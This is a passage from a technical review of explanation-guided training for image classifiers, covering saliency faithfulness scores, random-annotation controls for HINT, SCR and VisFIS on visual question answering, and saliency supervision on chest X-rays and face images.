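Invariance and alignment raised importance mass, the share of a map's total attribution that lies on the clothing, by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency raised it less, although it did more for accuracy. Training had supervised the plain gradient, and the improvement in the maps carried over to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. The repair would therefore look more successful to a developer who checked it with another gradient method than to one who used occlusion.

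Choosing the weights that gave the best maps made the maps improve more consistently, and invariance and alignment still improved them most. Someone who compared the objectives by their maps alone would have rejected the one that did most to repair the network.

### Why faithfulness can fall after a repair

Dembinsky and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with a neutral value, 5% of the image at a time, and checking whether the network still gave its original answer. They did this once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in the opposite order. A faithful map should make the answer change early in the former case and late in the latter. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the answer is unchanged after $i$ steps from the highest attribution, and 0 otherwise, and let $L_i$ be the same for the opposite order. The score over $n$ steps is

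$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3,$$

where the weights $w_i$ make the early steps count most.

When the background matched the label in 95% of the training images, the sufficiency objective made the convolutional network more accurate on random backgrounds and more reliant on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six saliency methods. When the shortcut was instead a square that predicted the label equally well, using all four objectives improved accuracy, increased reliance on the clothing and made the saliency maps overlap more with it, but the faithfulness score again fell across the methods.

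Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that, for the squares, supervision changed the map more than it changed the network. The supervised map highlighted the clothing, but the network was still partly sensitive to other things, and deleting pixels revealed the difference. This can't fully explain the results for the backgrounds, because sufficiency does not supervise the map.

The score may also fall because a repaired network uses evidence from more pixels. Suppose the maps of two networks both rank the pixels correctly, and both networks keep their answer for 15 of the 20 steps when the least important pixels are removed first. When the most important pixels are removed first, one network loses the square it relies on in the first step, so its answer changes immediately and its score is 5.48. The other relies on a whole shirt and keeps its answer for four steps, until too little of the shirt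 is left. Its score is 2.28, although its map is just as accurate. Part of the fall may therefore come from how the score works and not from worse maps.

In the case of the squares, the ordinary network scored high because its maps highlighted the square, and the network did depend on the square. The maps were faithful to the model, even though the model was wrong to rely on the square.

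## Experiments with wrong or random annotations

An explanation loss does more than tell a network where to look. It also competes with the task loss, often comes with extra training, and can shrink gradients everywhere, which sometimes helps by itself. To separate these effects from the information in the annotations, researchers train the same network again with meaningless annotations. The total gain in test accuracy then splits into two parts:

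$$A_{correct} - A_{none} = (A_{correct} - A_{random}) + (A_{random} - A_{none}).$$

If random annotations improve a network as much as correct ones do, the network did not improve by looking in the right place, even if its saliency maps are convincing. The gap between correct and random annotations can overstate the value of the correct ones, because wrong annotations may do harm. A method therefore has to beat both random annotations and training without any.

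### A test that reverses the usual answers

The best-known use of this control is in visual question answering, where a network receives a photograph and a question and chooses from a long list of possible answers. Many networks answer from habit, as with the yellow bananas. The VQA-CP dataset ("CP" stands for "changing priors") penalises such habits. It was made by grouping the questions in an existing dataset by their first few words and their answer, then assigning whole groups to either training or testing. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training questions but less common in the test questions.

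As a side effect of this design, anything that weakens a network's bias toward the most common training answers raises test accuracy, even if the network never uses the photograph. Suppose the answer to a certain type of yes-or-no question is "no" 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in the test. A network that always answers "no" scores 20% on the test, and one that guesses at random scores 50%.

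In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that ignores the photograph, looks up the question's type, and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions and 49% of the number questions right, more than any published method in their comparison. It scored 0.02% on all other questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. The paper also reports that most published methods exploited knowledge of how the dataset was built, and that researchers had chosen the settings for many methods using the test questions.

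### HINT and SCR with meaningless annotations

HINT and SCR, the two methods that train a network's sensitivity to image regions, had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 percentage points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with three kinds of meaningless annotations. In the first, they replaced each region's human importance $s$ with $1 - s$, which directs the network to the regions that people ignored. In the second, they gave every region a random importance and kept it throughout training. In the third, they drew new random values on every pass through the data. They also tested a loss that uses no annotations at all. The accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

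| Annotations | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

The ordinary network scored 84.0% in training and 40.1% on the test. HINT raised the test score by 8.1 points with human annotations and by 8.0 points with fixed random annotations. None of the differences in accuracy between human and meaningless annotations was statistically significant, but the human annotations did slightly change which questions the network got right. A network trained with human annotations and one trained with random annotations were both right or both wrong on 91 to 92% of the questions, compared with 97% for the two random versions of HINT.

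The loss without annotations trains the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside the usual training. With $p$ for the network's scores, $a$ for the correct ones, and BCE for the cross-entropy computed separately for each answer, it is

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, a) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0).$$

The second term contains no information about the image or the right answer. Its derivative with respect to an answer's raw score, before that score is converted into $p$, is $\lambda p$, so it pushes down the most likely answer hardest. If the network gives "no" 0.8 and "yes" 0.2, the push on "no" is four times as strong, which weakens the habit. When Shrestha and colleagues applied this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data, test accuracy rose to 48.9%, as much as with HINT or SCR, and training accuracy fell only to 78.0%.

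They also count the drops in training accuracy as evidence against the two methods, since a network that looked in the right place should do well on both sets of questions. This evidence is less convincing than the results with random annotations, because training accuracy also drops when a network stops using a real shortcut, as in the two-feature pneumonia model.

The gains were concentrated on questions where forgetting a habit helps most. With human annotations, HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on number questions, many of which require finding and counting objects, and from 47.2% to 47.5% on the remaining questions. For SCR, correct annotations may have mattered on these remaining questions, where accuracy was 48.0% with human annotations and 45.1% with random ones. But training with the loss that uses no annotations reached 47.8%,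 so the human annotations may only have avoided some damage.

Meaningless annotations may also have worked because of which questions people had annotated. Teney and colleagues point out that only some of the training questions had annotations, and that the answers to these happen to be distributed more like those in the test. Extra training on these questions might help whatever the annotations contain. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the loss without annotations also worked when Shrestha and colleagues applied it to the full training set (48.2%).

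### How little the networks' use of the image changed

Shrestha and colleagues also counted correct answers that were improperly grounded, where the region with the most influence on the answer was not among the three most relevant ones. Even with human annotations, 70.24% of correct answers were improperly grounded with HINT and 80.22% with SCR. Both figures were higher with meaningless annotations, so the human annotations had some effect on the network. But the rank correlation between the network's sensitivities and human importance was only 0.10 for HINT, up from 0.01 for the ordinary network.

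The control refutes the claim that HINT and SCR gained accuracy on VQA-CP by making networks look at the right regions. But the training hardly made networks look there, so the control does not show that doing so would be useless.

Selvaraju and colleagues had shown pairs of example maps in which the network trained with HINT highlighted more appropriate regions than the ordinary network, although both networks still answered wrongly in two of the examples. Shrestha and colleagues object that one can find examples to support either conclusion. In one of their examples, networks trained on inverted and random annotations correctly answered that a swimmer was surfing, although they were not sensitive to the swimmer.

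### VisFIS under random supervision

VisFIS, which combines training on altered inputs with two losses on the explanation, did pass the control. Ying and colleagues tested it on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact masks; GQA, which has photographs and questions generated from lists of the objects in them; and VQA-HAT, which has photographs and questions written by people. For each they made an ordinary test and a shifted one with different answer frequencies, and they chose the settings on ordinary data. For VQA-HAT they left out the yes/no and number questions. The accuracies, ordinary test first and shifted test second, were:

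| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Random regions removed, no annotations | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

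VisFIS improved accuracy on the shifted tests by 7.0, 3.1 and 2.5 points. With random annotations, it did worse than ordinary training on all six tests. HINT and SCR gained little or nothing on these tests, which suggests that their large gains on VQA-CP depended on the peculiarities of that test. With a stronger network, a transformer already trained on other images and text, VisFIS gained only 1.1 points on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, and this gain disappeared with random annotations.

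The comparison with random annotations overstates the benefit of VisFIS because random annotations do harm. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, the difference is 10.5 points, and 3.5 of those come from that harm. VisFIS beat the strongest baseline on that test, which uses no annotations and removes a new random selection of regions each time, by 4.7 points.

Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one of the four added terms at a time, leaving the other three correct. Accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test fell from 43.8% to 36.7% for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. The drop is probably largest for sufficiency because that term gives the network only the marked regions. A fixed wrong mask can hide the relevant object every time a question is repeated in training, which trains the network to guess. With a new random selection each time, the object is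 often still visible.

Random annotations did no harm when used for the fourth term, invariance (44.2%). This term penalises attributions on irrelevant regions, which makes it the most similar of the four to Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty. Used alone with correct annotations, it had added 2.1 points to ordinary training, but these results don't show that the gain came from the content of the annotations. The other three terms may have compensated for the random annotations, so testing the invariance term alone with random annotations would settle whether their content matters.

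### Plausible maps and correct answers

The most accurate network did not have the most plausible maps. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between a network's explanations and the human annotations was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 after training with VisFIS. Training with only the alignment term gave a correlation of 0.37, but accuracy on the shifted test was about two points lower than with all four VisFIS terms.

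Ying and colleagues examined 4 million predictions on CLEVR-XAI to see when an explanation's plausibility, meaning its agreement with the annotation, goes with accuracy. They rated an explanation as more faithful if the network stayed confident when only the highest-scoring regions remained and lost confidence when those regions were removed. For the most faithful explanations, the network was right about 90% of the time when plausibility was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

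This is consistent with networks answering correctly when they actually use the relevant regions, but it does not prove it, because an easy question about one large object might produce both a correct answer and a plausible, faithful explanation. In practice, a plausible map gives a developer little evidence that the answer is correct unless there is separate evidence that the map is faithful.

Other tests of "right reasons" added little to predictions of accuracy on shifted data. Ying and colleagues scored each network on its accuracy when it saw only relevant regions, the stability of its answers when irrelevant regions were added, and its confidence when it saw only irrelevant regions. VisFIS improved all three scores. The researchers then tried to predict the accuracy of 100 networks on the shifted test from measurements on ordinary data. Ordinary accuracy alone correlated with shifted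 accuracy at 0.863. Adding the three scores lowered the correlation to 0.852, while adding the network's average confidence raised it to 0.907. On GQA, adding the three scores raised the correlation slightly, from 0.859 to 0.875.

A developer can learn almost nothing from these scores about how a network will cope with a shift like this. The tests changed how often each answer occurs, but the scores measure how much the network depends on irrelevant parts of the image, so they might be more informative about other shifts, such as a change in backgrounds.

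### When the annotation points to the wrong object

Annotations can also be wrong by accident. The networks in these studies receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of the pixels. If the detector mistakes a cow for another animal, an annotation can point to the right place while the network receives the wrong information about it. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of their GQA training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. Matching by position alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 also matched in content.

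They therefore corrected the object lists in training, adding missing objects and fixing wrong names and properties. They tested with the detector's own lists, on the shifted questions for which those lists were complete. The gain from VisFIS over the same training without an explanation loss rose from 1.7 to 6.3 points. HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6, and SCR from a gain of 0.2 to 1.8. Supervising attention weights, which earlier studies had dismissed, now gained 3.6 points. Correcting the lists without any explanation loss gained 6.6 points, more than any of these methods.

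One comparison is close to the random-annotation control because it keeps the corrected lists and changes only the annotations. When the annotations marked objects by content as well as position, VisFIS improved from 66.4% to 68.8% and attention supervision from 64.0% to 66.2%, while HINT and SCR improved by less than a percentage point. The content of the annotations seems to matter for VisFIS and attention supervision. The small gains from HINT and SCR could come from regularisation, since the comparison includes no random annotations.

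The corrections did not consistently help on VQA-HAT. The available object labels covered only 80 kinds of object, and it is often unclear which objects a human-written question depends on. The corrections also require a full description of each image, so they are useful for studying these methods but not yet for building a better system.

The tests can also miss bad grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that about 72% of an ordinary network's correct answers on VQA-CP did not rely on the relevant objects. They then built a test in which the question stays the same but the relevant object changes, for example from a cat to a dog, and the correct answer changes with it. The same kind of network scored only 16.3%, and few of its correct answers were badly grounded. After training on corrected object lists, it scored 64.4%. High accuracy on this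 test is much better evidence that a network uses the relevant object than high accuracy on VQA-CP.

### Box-guided evidence routing

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, used wrong annotations to study a different outcome: whether a network's saliency maps cover the right object. Their method, box-guided evidence routing, never uses a saliency map in training. It adds a small gate after the last convolutional layer. If $H_u$ is the list of numbers in cell $u$ of the feature map and $U$ is the number of cells, the gate computes

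$$M_u = \sigma(v^T H_u + b), \qquad z = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u M_u H_u,$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The class scores depend only on $z$, so a cell with a gate value near 0 contributes almost nothing. Training adds a loss that pushes $M_u$ towards 1 inside a box around the object and towards 0 outside it. Once trained, the network needs no boxes. Liang and colleagues then compute an ordinary Grad-CAM map from the features $H$, before the gate.

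They tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species. To score the maps, they drew a box around the part of each map above a threshold and counted a hit if its intersection over union with the true box was high enough. They did this for required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, used the best threshold for each, and averaged the three hit rates. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | Localisation score | Accuracy |
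|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.584 | 74.9% |
| Gate, earlier layers frozen | 0.597 | 73.1% |
| Gate, boxes shuffled between images | 0.619 | 73.4% |
| Gate trained but not used for classification | 0.683 | 75.1% |
| Gate, full method | 0.715 | 74.8% |
| Direct supervision of a class map | 0.769 | 73.7% |

Shuffled boxes produced about a quarter of the gain from correct boxes. A box from another photograph still gives a rough indication of where the bird is, since the birds tend to be near the centre. The other three quarters depended on each photograph having its own box, so the content of the annotations clearly mattered here, whereas it had not mattered for HINT's accuracy.

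The gate mattered less. The network kept 76% of the gain when it classified from the ungated features and the gate affected it only through the added loss. With the earlier layers frozen, the gain almost vanished. The boxes therefore worked mainly by changing the features that the network computes. Restricting which cells could contribute to the answer added only 0.032.

Direct supervision applies the same loss to a map of the evidence for the correct class. It gave the best localisation, but accuracy was 1.1 points lower than with the gate (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). A developer who cares mainly about the maps might accept the lower accuracy. Neither method improved predictions, as the gate left accuracy on ordinary test photographs unchanged.

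### What localisation scores leave unproved

A high localisation score can come from the way the map is computed. Grad-CAM uses derivatives of the class score, which now passes through the gate, so the map can take on the gate's shape. To check this, Liang and colleagues recomputed the maps with the gate values treated as constants, which does not affect the predictions. For the network in the table, the score hardly changed (0.712). For an image transformer called Swin-T, the method had appeared to raise the score from 0.280 to 0.896, but with the gate held constant it was 0.256, below ordinary training. The original map had mostly shown the gate, which training had fitted to the boxes. In a third kind of network, ConvNeXt-T, the method made localisation worse.

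Even a map that passes this check does not show how the network will behave when the background changes. When strong noise or blur was applied to the background, the bird classifier's accuracy was 72.0% with the gate and 71.1% with ordinary training, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. When the bird was corrupted instead, accuracy was 2.1% with the gate and 4.8% without it. The gate thus made the network somewhat more sensitive to the bird, but there is little sign that it made the network more robust to background changes.

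Liang and colleagues also trained networks to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which the background was correlated with the species. With direct supervision, 62% of the map's total value lay on the animal, but the predictions still depended on the background. Without the misleading backgrounds, the networks were right only 50 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing, and swapping the background changed about 74% of their predictions. With the gate, the share on the animal was 35%, and the predictions depended on the background just as much.

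This is possible because earlier layers combine neighbouring areas of the image, so a cell in the last feature map contains information about more than its own area. The cells over a cat, for example, can also carry information about the sofa behind it. Supervising the gate or the map affects which cells contribute to the answer, but the network may still use the cells over the cat to recognise the sofa.

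## Studies on medical images

Doctors can often mark the evidence for a diagnosis on a scan, and the shortcuts in medical data usually come from how hospitals take and collect scans. This makes X-rays an obvious use for explanation-guided learning, and a harder test than images with pasted squares. Viviano and colleagues tested the common assumption that if a network performs well on new data, its saliency maps will highlight the relevant anatomy. They compared five training methods on one synthetic task and two X-ray tasks, measuring performance under distribution shift and how much the saliency maps overlapped with masks of the relevant regions. On the X-ray tasks, the two measures were largely unrelated.

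### ActDiff and its alternatives

Two of the five methods are gradient penalties, GradMask and Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty. The other three use the mask to alter the image. ActDiff keeps the pixels inside the mask, shuffles the rest to make a copy $x_{masked}$, and trains the network with the loss

$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{masked}) - o(x) \rVert_2,$$

where $o(x)$ are the network's internal values in a layer near the output. If the network recognises a disease by a mark in the corner of the scan, shuffling the corner changes these values and the penalty is large. The network can lower the penalty by ignoring the corner. It can also cheat by halving all its internal values, which halves the penalty, and doubling the weights of the last layer to restore the predictions.

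The adversarial variant replaces the distance with a second network, called a discriminator, which is trained to predict from the classifier's internal values whether an image was masked. The classifier is trained to make those predictions less accurate. This constraint is weaker than ActDiff's because it only requires the values for masked and unmasked images to have similar distributions, whereas ActDiff compares each image with its own masked copy.

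The simplest method trains the network on masked images alone and then tests it on ordinary ones.

### Counting crosses

In the synthetic task, each image contains one or two crosses, which can be anywhere, and the network has to predict how many there are. In the 500 training images, a small box is at the bottom left when there is one cross and at the bottom right when there are two. The box positions are swapped in the validation and test images, so a network that relies on the box ranks the images in reverse order and gets an AUC of 0.

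Ordinary training produced this result. ActDiff, the adversarial method and training on masked images taught the network to count, although the adversarial method was slow to converge. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from following the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached full performance. Across all the training runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also had a higher AUC.

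Training on masked images gave good predictions, but the saliency maps were poor and still highlighted the box. No training image contained an intact box, so the network was never trained to ignore one. But every test image contains a box, and if the network's response to it raises all the scores equally, their order doesn't change. The maps may therefore have correctly shown that the network depended on the box, even though this didn't hurt its predictions.

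### Hospital and camera view

For the first X-ray task, Viviano and colleagues combined scans from two sources and trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart. The source matched the diagnosis in 90% of the training scans, and the test scans reversed the relationship. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the source and the diagnosis were unrelated. ActDiff reached 0.73 and GradMask 0.74, but these gains were no larger than the variation between runs of ordinary training. Both methods also improved the overlap. Training on masked images performed best, although its maps highlighted the patients' shoulders even more than the ordinary network's maps did.

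The second task was to recognise pneumonia, with boxes drawn by radiologists as masks. The shortcut was the camera view. An X-ray beam can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and 90% of the training scans with pneumonia came from one view. In the validation and test scans, 90% came from the other. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Training | AUC, view reversed | Overlap, view reversed | AUC, no shift | Overlap, no shift |
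|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Masked images only | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

Overlap here is the IoU between the mask and an equal number of the map's brightest pixels. Because the two regions are the same size, an IoU of $J$ means that $2J/(1+J)$ of the bright pixels are inside the boxes. That share is roughly 23% for ordinary training, 26% for ActDiff and 36% for GradMask. The network with the best predictions under shift had almost the same overlap as the one with the worst. GradMask's maps overlapped the boxes much more, but its predictions were no better than guessing.

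An AUC of 0.20 shows how heavily the ordinary network relied on the view. Suppose a rule looks only at the view, and 90% of the healthy test scans come from the view that meant "pneumonia" in training. Counting pairs from the same view as coin tosses, its AUC on the test is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.10.$$

When the starting AUC is this far below 0.5, a method can raise it a lot by stopping the network from using the view, even if the network learns nothing about pneumonia. VQA-CP has the same problem, since random guessing there beat relying on a misleading pattern from training. Training on masked images raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.56, but the same method scored 0.50 on data without a shift, so these networks had probably learned very little. Only ActDiff and the adversarial method were clearly better than chance in both settings.

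ActDiff and the adversarial method both hurt performance when there was no shortcut to remove. Without a shift, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, and the adversarial method lowered it to 0.65. In the heart task, ActDiff lowered it from 0.93 to 0.80 in the main results and to 0.63 in an appendix, with wide variation between runs. GradMask barely lowered the AUC in either task. ActDiff is therefore a considerable risk for a developer who is not sure that the data contain a shortcut.

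### Whether the cause of failure has a location

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image, and they doubt that saliency maps can diagnose it. The camera view, for example, changes the appearance of the lungs, shoulders and torso together. The pixels inside a radiologist's box therefore also carry information about the view, and a mask can't remove it without removing what the radiologist marked. Achara and colleagues, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), point out that networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in which a person sees no sign of it. Someone inspecting a saliency map of such a network might see nothing wrong.

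The experiments are better evidence against using overlap to measure repair than for this explanation of the failures, because poor overlap can also come from an inaccurate map or a crude mask. The final version of the paper reduces the concern about inaccurate maps. It computes maps with integrated gradients and occlusion as well as plain gradients, and in the X-ray tasks overlap was only weakly related to AUC for all three. The masks are a bigger problem. In the heart task the mask was a circle, which only roughly marks where the evidence lies. Doctors judge heart size against the width of the chest, so a sound network might also use the edges of the chest.

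Tuning makes the comparison between methods even less certain. Viviano and colleagues searched for each method's settings with 20 trials, and found the gradient penalties especially sensitive to them. For Ross and colleagues' penalty, the search selected a weight of 0.0001 in both shifted X-ray tasks, the lowest value it allowed. In the view task, the result was almost identical to that of ordinary training, probably because the penalty was so weak. We can learn little from this result about what a stronger penalty would do.

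ActDiff has the opposite problem, because its gain did not depend on the penalty. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller penalty weights, the search for the view task selected about $10^{-12}$, and the AUC was 0.71, slightly better than before. A term multiplied by $10^{-12}$ should hardly influence training, although they suggest that even a tiny ActDiff penalty has a powerful effect on these scans. Other differences between the runs seem more likely to explain the gain. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was almost 600 times lower than for ordinary training. The network also processed shuffled copies of the scans, which may have affected how it normalises its internal values. A run with the same settings and a weight of exactly zero would have shown whether comparing masked and unmasked images contributed anything.

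All these results also depended on validation scans with the same reversed shortcut as the test scans. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues gave the validation scans the same shortcut as the training scans, as happens when a developer splits one dataset at random. They could no longer tune the penalties, so they set every weight to 1. In the view task, ActDiff then scored 0.33 and GradMask 0.37, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. In the heart task, some of the benefit remained, with scores of 0.64 for ordinary training, 0.69 for ActDiff, 0.74 for GradMask and 0.78 for training on masked images, which has no penalty weight to tune. Viviano and colleagues recommend taking the validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital, which doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

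### Plausible maps and wrong diagnoses at new hospitals

Saliency maps might still help catch individual mistakes, even if we can learn little about a network from their average overlap. Viviano and colleagues found that the average maps for right and wrong predictions looked clearly different in the synthetic task but not in the X-ray tasks.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on a much larger scale, with ordinary networks and no supervision of explanations. They trained a convolutional network and an image transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH, then tested them on other NIH scans and on scans from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about findings such as an enlarged heart. For each decision they computed the map's enrichment,

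$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}},$$

which is 1 for a map spread evenly over the image.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms. The convolutional network's maps had a median enrichment of about 1.6 for both correct and wrong reports. A random correct report had a higher enrichment than a random wrong one 48% of the time at NIH, which is no better than chance, and 62% of the time in Hanoi. The network's own confidence was higher for the correct report more often, 65% of the time at NIH and 69% in Hanoi.

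Enrichment is risky as a warning signal because its relationship to mistakes changed between hospitals. At NIH, maps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more mistakes after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi they went with fewer. An error detector fitted at NIH on both confidence and enrichment therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. Most of the change probably came from the mix of cases. Within single findings, enrichment was close to useless at both hospitals (51% and 53%), but the networks reported different findings at different rates, and some findings have more concentrated maps than others.

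In this study, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, although the network still ranked the scans fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. The cut-off for reporting the finding had been chosen on NIH scans and was wrong for Stanford. Choosing a new cut-off on a sample of local scans could correct this, but a saliency map would not have shown the need for one, because the failure did not come from any particular part of the image.

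Enrichment is a coarse measure because it counts anything inside the chest as plausible, including a pacemaker or the wrong part of a lung. A radiologist might notice faults that it misses. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps, so their result covers only automatic checks of this kind.

### Explanation losses with radiologists' boxes

The newest studies of explanation supervision on chest X-rays greatly improve the maps but leave open whether the networks became more robust. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, May 2026) compared seven versions of a Grad-CAM loss on VinDr-CXR, the collection of scans from the two Hanoi hospitals. Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks, each to detect one of seven findings. The versions differed in which output the map explains, such as the difference between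 the scores for "disease" and "no disease" or between their probabilities. Maps based on scores became more precise than maps based on probabilities, perhaps because the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

As the weight of the loss rose from 0.25 to 1, the median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the results varied more. A larger share of the map's total value lay inside the boxes, but the maps reached fewer of the boxes. This is predictable, because the loss only penalises highlights outside the boxes. Faruqui and Dubey tested the networks only on scans from the same collection, so they did not measure accuracy under distribution shift.

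*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, October 2026) trained each network to detect 14 findings at once. The table compares networks trained without an explanation loss to networks trained with the loss at a weight of 1.

| Network | Share of map inside the boxes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
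| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

A network's Grad-CAM maps are evidently much easier to change than its diagnoses, since the share inside the boxes rose four- to tenfold while F1 changed by less than four points and fell for one network. Most of the improvement in the convolutional network's maps came with the smallest weight tried, 0.1, which raised the share to 0.553.

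Faruqui and Dubey trained each network only once, so the changes in F1 could be chance. They also scored the maps with the method they had supervised, and state that better alignment does not establish the maps are causally faithful. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because 1,060 of the 1,500 test scans had no finding, so a program that always answered "no finding" would get 70.7% of the scans completely right. ViT-B/16 got 71.5% without the explanation loss and 73.6% with it. The test scans again came from the same collection, and the study did not measure accuracy under shift.

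An obvious next step would be to run these networks on scans from NIH or Stanford, as Chapagai and colleagues did with theirs. This would require no further annotation of the training data, and it could show whether a tenfold improvement in the maps has any benefit at another hospital.

### Training on what people mark or look at

People can also supply the target for a map, either by marking the regions they used to decide or by having their eye movements recorded. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) first used such markings for a task outside medicine, telling photographs of real people from computer-generated faces. They showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one generated, and asked them to tell the two apart and highlight the regions that supported their choice. People were right 69.2% of the time, whereas in an earlier experiment without highlighting they did no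 better than guessing. Boyd and colleagues kept the markings from correct answers and averaged them into one map per face, which gave 1,821 training images.

Their loss for each image is

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,\lVert s_{human} - s_{model} \rVert^2 - \alpha \log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\alpha$ balances the two goals. The model's map $s_{model}$ is a class activation map, the sum of the last feature maps weighted by the final layer's weights for the predicted class. Grad-CAM gives essentially the same map for networks of this type, but this version needs no gradients to compute, which makes training cheaper.

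This study did measure accuracy under shift. The test contained 100,000 real faces and 600,000 faces from six generators, five of which had produced none of the training images. Training on human markings gave better results than ordinary training for all four kinds of network. Ordinary training still gave worse results when it used seven times as many images from the original sources, and for two kinds of network the extra images reduced its performance.

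Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, extended the method to iris scans, where the task is to detect attempts to fool the scanner, and to chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the human maps came from an eye tracker that had followed radiologists as they wrote their reports. Each point they looked at for at least 150 milliseconds became a blurred spot, weighted by how long they looked. The network had to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. As a control, Boyd and colleagues replaced the human maps with automatic outlines of the face, iris or lungs. One convolutional network, DenseNet, had these AUCs:

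| Task | Test images | Ordinary | Automatic outlines | Human maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces | Mostly from new generators | 0.528 | 0.615 | 0.714 |
| Fake irises | Separate competition benchmark | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.929 |
| Chest X-rays | Same collection as training | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.762 |

The comparison with automatic outlines suggests that the human maps contained useful information beyond "look at the lungs", but the size of the advantage depends on the outlines and the tuning. In the face task, finer automatic outlines reached 0.670. The figures for human maps come from a search over 20 values of $\alpha$ and five ways of comparing the maps. With one general setting for all tasks and networks, human maps reached only 0.619 on the faces, about the same as the coarse outlines with their own tuned setting. On the X-rays, the general setting gave 0.756, so tuning mattered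 much less there.

The X-ray result measures ordinary accuracy, not accuracy under shift, because the training and test scans came from the same collection. The benefit is still practical, since ordinary training needed 6.1 times as many scans (about 12,000 instead of 2,000) to do equally well. *Follow My Eye* (2022) also found that using radiologists' gaze improved classification at every training-set size from 200 to 1,000 images, and that the maps concentrated more closely on the abnormality. Neither result shows that the network stopped using a shortcut. Gaze data may simply help the network locate small abnormalities that it would otherwise need many more examples to learn to find.

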